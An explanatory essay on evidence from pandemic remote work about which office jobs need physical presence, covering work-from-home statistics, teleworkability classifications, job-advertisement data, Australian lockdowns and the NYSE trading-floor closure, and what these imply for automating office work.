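# What remote work during COVID-19 showed about which office jobs need physical presence, and what it implies for automation

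## The office closures of 2020 and the argument from remote work to automation

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, governments across much of the world told people to stay at home, and employers closed their offices. Tens of millions of office workers continued their jobs from home. Remote work, meaning paid work away from the employer's premises and usually at home, had been rare until then, and few employers had good evidence about which parts of office work depend on having people in one building. The closures provided some of that evidence. Several economists and AI researchers have since argued from this experience that if everything a worker does reaches the employer through a screen, software might do it instead. In this debate, automation means a machine doing a task in place of a person. When the machine only helps a person who still does the task, economists call it augmentation.

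### How far work moved home

The most quoted figures come from the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, a monthly online survey of Americans aged 20 to 64 that Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom, Steven Davis and their co-workers have run since May 2020. In *Why Working From Home Will Stick*, Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2021) described a "mass social experiment" in which Americans worked nearly half of all paid hours at home between May and December 2020, compared with about 5% of workdays before the pandemic. They expected the share to settle at about 22%, and it has stayed slightly higher. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming (2026) summarizes the series as it is usually summarized, with 5% of US workdays in 2019, more than 60% at the peak and 25% in May 2026. *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom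 and colleagues, 2026) reports 26% for July 2026.

*Working from Home Has Increased More Modestly Than Many Believe* (2023), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out that the published line behind the 60% figure joined two different surveys. The 2019 figure of 4.7% came from a census questionnaire on how people got to work. The 61.5% for May 2020 came from the new online survey, which at that stage asked people only whether they were currently working at home, working on business premises or not working. The peak is therefore a share of people at work, and it excludes anyone who had just lost a job. In Brink News' *How Is Working From Home Working Out?*, Bloom reported that 42% of the US labour force was working from home that same month. The two numbers are consistent if roughly a third of the sample was not working.

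Narrower measures give a smaller jump. *Work from Home Before and After the COVID-19 Outbreak*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, counts only people who worked at home every workday, and puts their share of the employed at 7.6% in February 2020 and 31.4% in May. AEI compared figures only within the same survey and found a rise from 5.1% in 2019 to 16.3% in 2020 on the commuting question, and from 6.7% in 2019 to 21.7% in 2022 in time diaries. Bloom and Davis replied that the commuting question forces an all-or-nothing answer and so misses people who split their week. That objection to the commuting data is fair, but it hardly applies to the diaries, which record single days.

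Economists still disagree about how much work is now done from home. Buckman, Barrero and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Work from Home*, aligned the definitions and populations of several surveys and got a range of 18% to 28% of paid workdays for 2024. They prefer a figure of a quarter for 2025. Decker (2026), in *How Many People Work From Home?*, thinks the online surveys overestimate remote work and cites 19.8% of full days from the time diaries and 14.3% of hours from the government's monthly labour survey. A quarter is probably towards the top of the plausible range. But even AEI's estimate for 2023 was nearly three times the pre-pandemic rate, so the dispute is about how large the lasting increase is.

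Much of that change is part-time. In the year to August 2026, according to Barrero and colleagues, 12% of full-time US employees were fully remote, 26% were hybrid (splitting the week between home and the office), and 62% were on site every day. People with graduate degrees worked about 33% of their days at home in 2026, compared with about 19% for people with no more than a high school education.

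### Possible, as good, and sustainable

A task is one activity within a job, such as drafting a report or training a new colleague. An occupation, such as accountant, is a category of jobs that typically involve the same tasks. Discussions of remote work tend to conflate three claims: that a person can do a given task at home, that they do it as well there as in the office, and that the whole job keeps functioning for years with nobody ever present. There is a different kind of evidence for each claim.

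The closures of spring 2020 settled many questions about what people can do at home by forcing them to try. In *Covid-19 has shown how easy it is to automate white-collar work*, a WIRED article, Susskind (2020) recalled doctors who had found online appointments implausible and lawyers who had insisted that courts could never sit virtually. By his figures, the share of doctors' appointments held remotely rose from under 1% the year before to about 93%. This shows that remote appointments were possible, but not whether doctors detected the same illnesses as they would have in person.

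Judging the quality of remote work requires a comparison, which was hard to make in 2020. Schools were shut, people were ill, and demand collapsed in some trades while it boomed in others, so changes in a firm's output after March can't be attributed to remote work alone. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar group that was not. If output per head falls by 8% in a team that goes home and by 3% in a similar team that stays in the office, the method attributes the 5-point difference to the move. This assumes that output in both teams would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which researchers can test but never fully confirm.

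A few months of lockdown provided the weakest evidence for the claim about whole jobs over years. The IMF's *RIP office?* (2020) pointed out that while the virus remained a threat, nobody could tell real cultural change from "successful contingency adaptation". People who went home in March 2020 already knew their colleagues and clients. Frey and Osborne's *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023) mentions that venture capital investors who could no longer meet founders relied on their existing networks and on partners they had worked with before. The industry kept going partly because of relationships formed before the closures, and such relationships can weaken. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Remote Work Isn’t Working* (2026) presents research by the management scholar Peter Cappelli suggesting that remote work erodes the personal bonds that help people collaborate.

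Office attendance does not prove that a job needs physical presence. Emanuel and Harrington (2026), in *Remote Work from the Office*, surveyed college-educated Americans and found that on roughly half of their in-office days they do only Zoom calls or solo work, mainly because their teammates sit in other offices or at home. The popularity of hybrid work is similarly ambiguous. It might mean that most office jobs need some presence, but Barrero and colleagues also find that employers offer fewer fully remote jobs than employees want, so the amount of remote work depends on managers' preferences as well as on the work itself.

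### The argument in steps

The inference from remote work to automation can be laid out like this:

1. When a person does a task remotely, everything the task takes in and puts out passes through a digital channel: files, messages, speech, video.
2. Software can use the same channel. It can receive the files and the speech, and it can send back documents, clicks or a voice.
3. So nothing physical stands between the software and the task, and nobody has to build a robot.
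4. Only ability is left. Once software turns those inputs into those outputs as well as a person does, an employer can automate the task.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, described a "laptop rule" in a podcast in December 2025. According to Storyboard18, the rule is that a job someone can do entirely with a screen, keyboard, camera, speaker, microphone and mouse is cognitive work, and therefore more exposed to advanced AI.

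Automating a job that can be done remotely does not require a robot, which removes a large obstacle. But the office closures of 2020 showed only that people, with ordinary human abilities, could do such jobs through a laptop, which is not evidence that software could do them. Nor does a need for physical presence today rule out automation, since the task may later be done without it. Frey and Osborne give the example of lamplighters. Engineers automated their work without a ladder-carrying robot by putting the lamps on electric circuits and controlling them from substations.

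The first step is weaker than it looks because people working from home also use context they learned in the office. A payroll clerk may receive every form by email and still rely on knowing, from six years of working down the corridor, that one department's figures always arrive wrong in December. Economists call this tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and working beside others and do not write down. Codified knowledge is recorded in documents, records and rules. Software that receives the clerk's emails gets only the codified knowledge. How much this gap matters varies from firm to firm, and firms can narrow it by writing more down, which Deming argues remote work pushed them to do.

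Teaching raises a different problem, because the description in step 1 tends to leave it out as an output. Besides preparing accounts, a senior accountant trains other accountants over ten years, largely by answering their questions and correcting their work. An employer could automate every document the department delivers and discover much later that nobody is left who can check them.

Trust also affects which work can be automated. Frey and Osborne note that Amazon gives leading brands such as Nestlé a human account manager and uses AI for smaller contracts that might not otherwise justify the time. Their rule of thumb is that the more transactional a relationship is, the more easily it can be automated. The trade economist Richard Baldwin makes a similar point about non-verbal communication in Global Challenges' *Covid, Hysteresis, and the Future of Work* (2020). He cites experiments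 in which words carry less than 30% of the information that people exchange face to face, and estimates as low as 7%. The lowest figure comes from laboratory work on how listeners judge feelings from single words, so it is a poor guide to a budget meeting, and video calls also convey faces and tone. The commercial argument, that some clients pay to deal with a person, seems sounder than the psychological one.

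Step 4 fails where the law requires a licensed person to sign an audit or a prescription and answer for it, because even excellent software cannot meet that requirement. An auditor is as liable at home as in the office, so even if a job can be done remotely, the software's ability is not always the only barrier to automating it. The New Statesman (2020) reported a similar point from Frey, who complained that readers had confused jobs at risk of automation with jobs that firms will actually automate. Whether firms automate a job also depends on their appetite for doing so and on politics.

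These objections are not equally strong. Those based on context and trust can weaken as firms keep better records and customers get used to machines. Where the objections apply to only some steps of a task, the likely result is augmentation, in which software does most of the task and a person does the rest.

### Exposure scores

Much of the research uses a measure called AI exposure, which scores how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. It does not count jobs lost. The scores are often based on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks and working conditions of about a thousand occupations. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), at MIT, drew more than 3,000 tasks from O*NET categories that they describe as "text-based and thus LLM-addressable". An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The inference from "text-based" to "LLM-addressable"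 combines the first three steps of the argument. The researchers did test AI's ability to do the tasks. Workers from the occupations concerned made more than 17,000 evaluations, which showed that AI performance was high and improving rapidly across a wide range of tasks.

Other exposure scores rely on stronger assumptions. The *US Job Market Visualizer*, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, uses a language model to rate the exposure of 342 occupations from 0 to 10. Construction labourers and roofers scored 1 and barbers 2, Fortune (2026) reported. The model is instructed that exposure is "inherently high (7+)" if a person can do the job entirely from a home office on a computer, so a finding that remote jobs score high on this scale only reflects the instruction. Karpathy warns that a high score does not predict that a job will disappear, because demand may grow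 and because regulation or a preference for human workers may intervene. CSEP's assessment of the tool adds that exposure does not show whether AI will replace workers or complement them.

Anthropic, the AI company, tries to separate what AI could do from what people use it for. By the theoretical measure it cites, language models could do or speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones. Its own measure starts from observed use of its models, giving full weight to automated use and half weight to use that assists a person. Fortune reported that actual adoption was a fraction of the theoretical figure.

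### Who drew the inference

Susskind's WIRED article has the boldest title, but its text is more careful. He called the closures a "massive unplanned pilot scheme", but also wrote that most white-collar workers were doing their jobs as they always had, only at a distance. His case for automation was about motive. He argued that the main barriers "were cultural", and that professionals who had watched their objections collapse within weeks would now think more radically. Employers also had a new reason to prefer machines, which do not fall ill or need to keep their distance. He thought this pressure would build as long as there was no vaccine, and vaccines arrived within months. Their arrival did not affect his cultural argument, but a profession's acceptance of video calls does not mean that it has accepted being replaced.

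In May 2020, Baldwin predicted that firms under pressure to cut costs would replace domestic office workers with "telemigrants", people abroad who work in a firm's offices over the internet, and with "white-collar robots", his name for office software ranging from chatbots to more capable AI. He thought the change would last because firms had spent money on remote working that they would not get back by reversing course. He also reasoned that a firm finds it easier to automate a job after laying off the person who held it. He expected the jobs that came back to be those with many tasks that neither telemigrants nor software could do.

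The part of the argument about telemigrants is older than the pandemic. The economist Alan Blinder had already sorted jobs by "offshorability", meaning whether someone in another country could do them. In Baldwin's summary, the safest sectors were mostly those where the worker has to be on site, such as restaurants, construction and health care.

Baldwin cited Blinder's work alongside the newer estimate that 37% of US jobs could be done remotely. But offshoring and automation need different evidence. If an accountant in Ohio can do the job from home, another person, such as an equally good accountant in Manila, could probably do it too. Concluding that software could do it requires the further premise that software has the ability, so Baldwin treated the two threats separately. He doubted that machines would soon match human judgement or empathy, citing too little computing power, the wrong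 data and learning methods that only shallowly imitate the brain.

By 2023 some of those doubts had weakened. A decade earlier Frey and Osborne had estimated that 47% of US jobs were exposed to automation, and had counted work that needs social intelligence as safe. They revised this after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI might now replace people in much of the work done online, they argued, and so "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be potentially automated". Later writers rely on this sentence, but it was based on watching chatbots hold conversations and hardly at all on the pandemic. Frey and Osborne expected many occupations without in-person contact, such as telemarketers and call centre operators, to disappear, but thought that firms would not use AI with long-standing customers or for high-stakes decisions while it still made things up. They also suspected that language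 models were near the limit of their abilities, which is hard to defend given the results of Li and colleagues. Oxford's announcement, *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* (Frey, 2023), changed the sentence to "remote jobs are more likely to be automated". This extends the claim from tasks to whole jobs, even though one task may keep the rest of a job from being automated.

Nick Bloom argues that AI threatens fully remote jobs more than hybrid ones. "If I were fully remote, you could replicate me with A.I.," he told a webinar in August 2023 (Thier, 2023, *WFH guru Nick Bloom says A.I. is already coming for fully remote jobs*, Fortune). He put call centres, data entry and payroll at real risk within three to five years, a period that began in August 2026 and ends in August 2028. He thought people who come in two or three days a week were much safer, because robots are too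 clumsy to replace them in person and chatbots lack empathy, and he expected AI mostly to help them. But the same argument applies to the days a hybrid worker spends at home. If software took over what such a person does on Mondays and Fridays, the employer might need fewer people for the rest of the week. Bloom's distinction holds only where the tasks done at home are hard to separate from those done in the office. In the survey he helps to run, hybrid workers use AI the most, which fits his prediction, but they are also the best paid of the groups compared, which may explain the pattern just as well.

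## Classifying jobs by whether they can be done at home

The estimate Baldwin cited, that people could do 37% of US jobs remotely, comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020). Dingel and Neiman calculated it in the spring of 2020 from surveys that workers had answered before the pandemic, so it was a prediction that can be checked against later data on who worked from home and who still does. The estimate also matters for automation, because the argument that software can take over remote work applies only to the share of the economy's work that people can do remotely.

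### How the rule works

O*NET has no question about whether people can do a job from home, so Dingel and Neiman looked for answers that rule it out. They used two of its questionnaires, one on working conditions and one on how important various activities are to the job. A typical occupation had about 25 respondents for each question. They assumed an occupation could be done at home unless it met at least one of 15 conditions.

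Seven of the conditions concern the working environment. An occupation fails if the average worker in it uses email less than once a month, deals with violent people at least once a week, is exposed to disease or infection at least once a week, or risks minor burns, cuts, bites or stings at least once a week. It also fails if the average worker spends most of the time walking or running, or most of the time wearing protective equipment, or if most workers say they are outdoors every day.

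The other eight concern activities. An occupation fails if workers rate any of these as very important:

- general physical activity
- handling and moving objects
- controlling machines other than computers and vehicles
- operating vehicles or mechanized equipment
- performing for the public or working directly with it
- repairing mechanical equipment
- repairing electronic equipment
- inspecting equipment, structures or materials

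An occupation that meets none of the 15 conditions is teleworkable, meaning that people could do it entirely from home, even if they don't or would do it less well there.

Some conditions exclude far more jobs than others. The condition on protective equipment excludes occupations that hold 39% of US jobs, and the one on walking or running excludes 29%, while the one on daily outdoor work excludes only 4%. Most excluded occupations fail several conditions. Only 14% of jobs are in occupations that fail just one, and for more than half of those jobs that condition is working with the public. Without it, the estimated share of jobs that can be done at home would rise from 37% to nearly 46%. Relying on this condition is a weakness when studying office work, because contact with the public can often take place by telephone.

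Dingel and Neiman scored each occupation one if it could be done at home and zero if it could not. To estimate the share of jobs that could be done at home, they averaged these scores, weighting each occupation by its 2018 employment. For the share of wages, they also weighted by pay. In an imaginary economy of 30 accountants earning $40 an hour and 70 roofers earning $25, 30% of jobs would be teleworkable, and those jobs would account for 41% of wages. For the United States, the same calculation gives 37% of jobs and 46% of wages, assuming everyone works the same hours. This implies that teleworkable jobs pay about 45% more on average than other jobs.

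Dingel and Neiman call 37% an upper bound, since the rule ignores everything that would make working from home merely difficult.

### Accountants, tax preparers and teachers

Accountants easily meet the rule's criteria. They use email constantly and work indoors at a desk. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' factsheet on the job's physical demands, *Accountants and auditors*, fewer than 0.5% use protective equipment against noise, and only 3.8% have to work in low postures such as crouching. Driving, repairing equipment and operating machinery are not important to their work. The question about dealing with the public is the only one that might rule them out, but most accountants deal with clients and colleagues they already know. The rule therefore classifies every accountant in the country as able to work entirely from home.

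Tax preparers, examiners and collectors fail the test, although much of their work involves the same kinds of forms. This is probably because of the question about the public. Fundraisers, travel agents and telephone operators also fail. Mail clerks, couriers and office machine operators pass because none of their answers crosses a threshold.

Dingel and Neiman found these oddities by checking the rule against their own judgement. Each of them scored every occupation by hand, and they agreed about 85% of the time. In the first version of their paper, the hand scores classed 32% of jobs and 42% of wages as teleworkable. The two methods give similar totals partly because their disagreements run in both directions and cancel out. The 37% is therefore more trustworthy than the rule's classification of any particular occupation, which is what people rely on when they use the list to decide which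 jobs are at risk from software.

The rule also averages answers within each occupation before classifying it, so an accountant who spends every week at clients' warehouses gets the same classification as one who works only on spreadsheets. Apart from the email question, all of its conditions concern physical work, danger or the public, so it doesn't account for senior accountants training juniors by sitting beside them.

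Teachers are the largest group for whom this matters. The country has 8.8 million of them, and the rule counts 98% as teleworkable. Dingel and Neiman thought this sensible because so many schools were then teaching online. Reclassifying teachers as unable to work from home would lower the national estimate by about six percentage points, to 31%. Adams-Prassl, Boneva and colleagues (2020) surveyed US and UK workers that spring for *Work That Can Be Done from Home*. Although teachers had shown that remote lessons were possible, respondents in education said they could do, on average, only 35% of their tasks from home.

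Schools' later behaviour fits the teachers' answers better than it fits the rule. In *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, a study of job advertisements, Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026) accept that kindergarten teachers can work through a virtual classroom, but find that advertisements for these teachers offer remote work less often than those for almost any other job. They add, on anecdotal evidence, that remote teaching was very taxing for staff and that schools gave it up as soon as they could. This evidence doesn't measure how much children learned. Schools also look after children while their parents work, which a video lesson can't do, and that alone might have been enough to bring teachers back.

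### What people did in 2020

The best check on the prediction from that year is the Remote Life Survey, which Brynjolfsson, Horton and colleagues carried out with the polling company Gallup in October and November 2020 (*How Many Americans Work Remotely?*, 2023). The survey reached 6,672 adults. It reached 623 of them by post because online surveys miss people without internet access, who are less likely to work from home. Among people who had a job both before and during the pandemic, 31.6% said they had always worked from home in the past month, and 53.5% said they had worked from home at least once.

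The first number is a little under 37%, which is consistent with 37% being an upper bound. But the comparison makes the rule look slightly more accurate than it is, because the sample includes only people who kept their jobs. Many waiters and shop assistants had lost theirs, and leaving them out raises the share at home. The second number is well above 37% because the rule counts only jobs that people could do entirely from home, and many more people can take some of their work home. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude people who already worked from home before February 2020, the 53.5% falls to 28.2%, so nearly half of those who worked at home that autumn had at least some earlier experience of it.

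Comparing industries tests the rule better than comparing totals, where errors can cancel out. Dingel and Neiman report that in the Dallas Fed researchers' survey of May 2020, the industries with the highest predicted shares were also those where the most people worked from home. In the UK, the rule predicts a little over 40%, and firms on a panel set up by the Bank of England said that 37% of their employees were at home in April and May.

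The rule does worse at the level of individual workers. Adams-Prassl and colleagues asked nearly 25,000 people in the US and the UK, in three rounds between March and May 2020, what percentage of their job's tasks they could do from home. The average was around 40% in both countries. In a US survey before the pandemic, the median answer to a similar question was 6%. A median and an average aren't directly comparable, and the 2020 sample had a higher share of graduates than the workforce does, but the difference is large enough to suggest that people raised their estimates once they had to try working from home.

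| Occupation group | Jobs possible entirely from home (Dingel and Neiman) | Average share of tasks possible from home (Adams-Prassl and colleagues) | Workers who could do all their tasks at home | Workers who could do none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 100% | 68% | 16% | 2% |
| Education and library | 98% | 35% | 6% | 16% |
| Legal | 97% | 54% | 6% | 7% |
| Business and financial | 88% | 63% | 14% | 5% |
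| Management | 87% | 56% | 9% | 7% |
| Office and administrative support | 65% | 54% | 16% | 16% |
| Architecture and engineering | 61% | 55% | 6% | 4% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 5% | 25% | 4% | 36% |
| Food preparation and serving | 0% | 14% | 2% | 53% |

The two measures rank the groups in much the same order, but the workers' answers are far less extreme. Groups with the same average can also differ widely in how their answers are spread. Most architects and engineers said they could do a moderate share of their work at home, while many office support staff put their share near zero and many others put it near 100%. "Office clerk" therefore covers at least two kinds of job that differ in how much physical presence they need.

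Adams-Prassl and colleagues find that occupation and industry together account for only about a quarter of the variation in people's answers. The answers do contain information about individuals, because they helped predict who lost their job in 2020, beyond what occupation and industry predicted. Adams-Prassl and colleagues argue that the answers aren't just noise because the occupation averages in the US and the UK have a correlation of 0.96. That correlation is poor evidence, because averaging over hundreds of people removes noise, so the averages would agree even if individuals had answered carelessly. A quarter probably understates how much occupation matters, since some of the remaining variation is likely to be noise in individual answers.

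No more than 16% of workers in any occupation group said they could do all their tasks from home, yet in the Remote Life Survey nearly a third of Americans in steady employment were always working from home by October. Some people who could do almost everything may have answered 95% rather than 100%, and more people had worked out how to manage by the autumn. But many people probably also worked entirely from home without doing their whole job, putting off site visits, letting filing pile up or passing it to a colleague who still went in. A firm can run like that for months and look from the outside the same as a firm whose work is fully remote.

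### From occupations to tasks

Software takes over tasks more readily than whole occupations, so a count of tasks is more useful for thinking about automation. Matthew Barnett made one for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, as an input to a model of economic growth. He used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to label every task in O*NET as remote or not from its description, and he checked a small random selection by hand. A task counted as remote if a person could do it entirely from home with a computer, digital tools and an internet connection.

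About 34% of tasks were labelled remote, but only 18% of occupations had all three of their most important tasks labelled remote, and 13% had all of their top five.

Much of the difference arises because one in-person task among the five is enough to disqualify an occupation. If the 34% of tasks that are remote were scattered at random, about 4% of occupations would have their top three tasks all remote (0.34³) and about 0.5% their top five (0.34⁵). If every occupation were either wholly remote or wholly in person, both figures would be 34%. The actual figures lie between these extremes. Remote tasks cluster in certain occupations, but occupations with many of them usually also have an important task that must be done in person. Assuming for simplicity that all occupations have the same number of tasks, the 13% that qualify can account for at most 13 of the 34 percentage points, so more than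 half of all remote tasks belong to occupations with at least one important in-person task.

If software could do every task that can be done remotely, it could take over the main work of roughly one occupation in eight and parts of many others. In those others, the effect on jobs depends on whether an employer can separate the remaining tasks and give them to fewer people. A law firm could perhaps send one person to court in place of three, but a nurse who no longer had to write up notes would still have the same patients to care for.

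Barnett was surprised that his result fell so far below Dingel and Neiman's 37%. He suggests that the pandemic temporarily lowered standards for adequate remote service, and that their classification was made for that situation. This can explain only part of the gap, because the O*NET surveys behind the 37% predate the pandemic. Lower standards could have affected which conditions Dingel and Neiman chose and their view of how teachers were classified, but not what workers had told O*NET.

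Two differences in method probably matter more. Dingel and Neiman count an occupation as remote unless an answer rules it out, whereas Barnett counts one only if each of its main tasks is labeled remote. The 37% is also a share of jobs, in which 8.8 million teachers count heavily, while the 13% is a share of occupations. Neither figure is definitive, but the lower one seems the safer guide to which whole jobs software could do without any physical help, and it agrees better with what workers said about themselves. However, it relies on an older model's labels for one-line task descriptions, which often don't show where a task has to be done. "Advise clients", for instance, might mean a phone call or a visit.

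### Which jobs stayed remote

In 2020, Alexander Bartik and his co-authors surveyed firms and forecast from their answers that much of the shift to remote work would last. By 2026, employers had been free for several years to call everyone back. Hansen and colleagues have tested such forecasts on nearly 600 million job advertisements from five English-speaking countries, dated January 2014 to June 2026. They trained a language model on 30,000 human judgements to recognize advertisements that explicitly offer at least one remote day a week. The measure counts hybrid and fully remote jobs together, and it understates remote work because it misses employers who allow it without advertising it. But its ranking of occupations closely matches that of the government's monthly labour survey.

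In the US, the share of job advertisements offering remote work rose from about 3.5% in 2019 to between 9% and 10% in mid-2026. In the UK, it rose from about 2% to nearly 17%. New Zealand is the only country where the share has clearly fallen from its peak, and it remains well above its old level. Legal occupations now lead in the US, at 4.7 times their 2019 share, and the shares in computing and finance have also grown several-fold. In 2024, 23.4% of advertisements asking for a bachelor's degree offered remote work, compared with 5.2% of those asking for no more than high school.

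Dingel and Neiman's list partly predicts which occupations offer remote work. In the occupations they called teleworkable, an average of 16% of US advertisements offered remote work in 2025, compared with 4% in the others. But the share ranges from almost nothing to 59% in the first group and from zero to 38% in the second. Their rule classifies travel agents as not teleworkable, yet about a third of advertisements for travel agents offered remote work both before and after the pandemic, among the highest shares of any occupation. An occupation's share in 2019 is a better predictor. It accounts for 61% of the variation across occupations in 2025, which suggests that the pandemic mostly enlarged an existing pattern.

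Differences between employers are harder to explain if a job's tasks determine whether it is done remotely. In 2022, Boeing and Lockheed Martin both offered remote work in about half of their advertisements for managers. By 2025, Lockheed Martin offered it in nearly all of them and Boeing in about 10%. Over the same years, the share of advertisements for engineers that offered remote work fell from about a third to 6.5% at Honda and rose to 36% at General Motors. Hansen and colleagues compared firms occupation by occupation and found that the firm accounted for 69% of the variation in remote work offers and the occupation for 24%.

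Some of this must come from wording, since a company that pastes the same paragraph about flexibility into every advertisement will look more uniform than it is. But the advertisements generally match the Flex Index, a separate record of employers' stated policies. Firms that the index lists as fully on site offer remote work in 6.9% of their advertisements on average, compared with 37.5% for fully flexible firms.

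Managing people at Boeing probably doesn't need much more physical presence than managing them at Lockheed Martin. Hansen and colleagues conclude that in many occupations, remote work depends on how an organization chooses to run itself and only partly on technical limits. A company's attendance policy is therefore poor evidence of whether its work could be automated. If Lockheed Martin's managers can do their jobs through a laptop, Boeing's probably could too, and bringing them back to the office doesn't mean software can't do their tasks.

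### Need, habit or bargaining power

Remote work might have lasted where the job didn't require people to be present, where they had got used to working from home, or where they could insist on it. Australia's lockdowns make it unusually easy to separate the first explanation from the second. After a national lockdown in early 2020, local outbreaks led to long further lockdowns in Victoria, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, while the other states had only short ones. *A new equilibrium* (Ketter, Morris and Yu, 2025) uses difference-in-differences to compare office workers in the two groups, with data on about 10,000 people from a household survey that had asked about working from home since 2002.

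In 2019, 8% to 9% of hours were worked at home in both groups. By 2021 the share was 59% in the locked-down states and 23% in the others. After adjusting for occupation, industry and other differences, Ketter and colleagues attribute 28 percentage points to the longer lockdowns in 2020 and 2021, and find that 10 points, or about half a day a week, remained in 2022 and 2023, when no restrictions were in force. The lasting effect grew with the length of the lockdown. There was no clear lasting effect in the Capital Territory, which had 46 extra days, but the effect was 8.9 points in New South Wales, which had 90, and 12.3 points in Victoria, which had 206.

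An accountant in Melbourne does much the same work as one in Brisbane, so the 10-point gap must come from something about having spent longer at home, not from the tasks. Habit is part of it, but people and firms had also spent money and made other changes to suit remote work. Office workers in the locked-down states were more likely to move house, and those who moved went further from the city centre. Searches for monitors and office chairs rose. Office vacancy in the three capitals reached 3.5 times its pre-pandemic level, while it stayed flat or fell in the other states. These changes would make returning to the office harder even for someone who had never liked working at home.

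About half of the extra people whom the long lockdowns pushed into doing at least some work at home were still doing so in 2022 and 2023, but only 11% of those pushed into fully remote work were still fully remote. This return to the office after two years of practice at remote work is the best evidence in the Australian data that most office jobs benefit from some presence, and Ketter and colleagues read it that way. But the data would look the same if managers had simply required people to come in.

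Bargaining power is the hardest of the three to measure. Hansen and colleagues cite survey evidence that a typical worker would give up about 6% of salary for the option of some remote days, so an employer short of applicants can attract them cheaply by offering it. Remote offers have also risen most where commutes are longest. By mid-2026, 10.6% of advertisements offered remote work in the third of US metropolitan areas with the longest commutes, compared with 7.6% where commutes are shortest. The two shares were nearly equal before 2020. The mix of jobs differs between these areas, but a long commute does not by itself change what an office job requires.

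The share of jobs advertised as remote varies most with the experience required. In 2024, 5.6% of US advertisements asking for less than a year's experience offered remote work, compared with 31.8% of those asking for seven to nine years. This may reflect bargaining power, since senior people are scarce and can ask for more. It may also reflect juniors' need to be in the office, since senior people need less teaching and already know how an organization works. The advertisement data are consistent with both explanations.

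## The New York Stock Exchange without its trading floor

Job advertisements and surveys record where people work, but not how well. Stock exchanges keep a much better record of quality because their computers timestamp every order and price. When the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) closed its trading floor in March 2020, economists could measure what changed within days and compare its stocks with those on Nasdaq, a rival exchange that has no floor.

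### What floor brokers did

By the time its trading floor closed in 2020, the New York Stock Exchange seemed to have little need for one. About 80% of its trading volume was electronic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020), and the number of floor brokers had fallen from about 2,000 a few decades earlier to a few hundred.

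A floor broker is an independent member of the exchange who buys and sells shares for clients such as investment funds, brokerage firms and wealthy individuals. A fund that wants to sell two million shares without pushing the price down might give the order to a broker and let the broker choose when to sell. The broker looks for the best price by bidding against other brokers and dealing with the stock's designated market maker, a firm that must continually quote prices at which it will buy and sell that stock. Algorithms produce most of the market makers' quotes, but these firms also keep people on the floor who can run the opening and closing auctions by hand.

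In the closing auction at 4pm, the exchange collects the outstanding orders for a stock and finds the single price at which the most shares can be traded. Funds value their holdings at that price, and index funds generally have to trade at it. Hu and Murphy (2020) calculate in *Vestigial Tails?* that closing auctions made up almost 11% of trading volume in 2018.

In this auction, floor brokers could enter, change or cancel "D-Orders" (discretionary orders) until ten seconds before the close, while other traders had to submit ordinary orders by 3:50pm. D-Orders made up about a third of the auction's volume. Since August 2019, brokers had entered them electronically, like any other order, even when working on the floor.

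### The closure and the two reopenings

The exchange closed the floor on 23 March, after two people there tested positive for the virus. Electronic trading continued, whereas all trading had stopped when the attacks of September 11 and Hurricane Sandy emptied the floor. McCrank (2020), in *NY Stock Exchange Partially Reopens Trading Floor; Traders, Staff Sign Liability Waivers*, reported that the exchange ran "almost seamlessly" through record volumes and a 37% rally in share prices.

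Market makers kept working from other locations, but floor brokers could not execute trades while the floor was shut, so the closure didn't show how well brokers would have worked from home. It removed the brokers, their conversations and their D-Orders on the same day. The exchange's software also took over the auctions that had been run by hand, operating within fixed price limits.

The trading floor reopened in stages. About 80 brokers, a quarter of the usual number, returned on 26 May, according to *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* (2020) by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group. Some market makers followed on 17 June. The rules for that stage still banned spoken bids, but brokers could talk to market makers if they kept their distance (NYSE, 2020).

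| Period in 2020 | Floor brokers | Market makers | Auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 23 March | On the floor | On the floor, with algorithms | By hand or electronic |
| 23 March to 25 May | Unable to trade | Remote | Electronic |
| 26 May to 16 June | Some on the floor | Remote | Electronic |
| From 17 June | Some on the floor | Some on the floor | By hand or electronic |

### Wider spreads and larger pricing errors

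*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) used difference-in-differences to estimate what the market lost without floor traders. It compared NYSE-listed stocks, which lost their floor traders, with similar Nasdaq stocks, which had none. The pandemic was disrupting every market that spring, and SIFMA put the rise in average spreads at 53%.

The bid-ask spread is the gap between the highest price any buyer is offering and the lowest price any seller will accept. If those are $50.00 and $50.04, the spread is 4 cents, and someone who buys a share and immediately sells it loses that much. A pricing error is the difference between a stock's trading price and the price that the available information would justify. Nobody can observe the justified price, so economists estimate the error from price movements that soon reverse.

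Both measures rose on the NYSE relative to Nasdaq. The University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch teaches, reports that pricing errors increased by 2% to 6%. At that rate, a stock that had typically traded 2 cents away from its justified price would have traded at most 2.12 cents away with the floor closed. Such amounts add up because the exchange handles several billion shares a day, but an individual investor would hardly have noticed.

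The timing of the effects suggests that people were most useful around the opening and closing auctions, where the damage was greatest in the 2020 version of the study, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*. Brogaard and colleagues connected this with the theory that machines take over routine tasks, which follow precise rules, more readily than complex ones. Finding the first price of the day for a company in trouble is less routine than matching small orders at noon. On the day the floor reopened, two stocks opened late after trading halts, including the car rental company Hertz, which had just filed for bankruptcy. NYSE (2020) reported that floor brokers accounted for more than 27% of the volume in both stocks' opening auctions.

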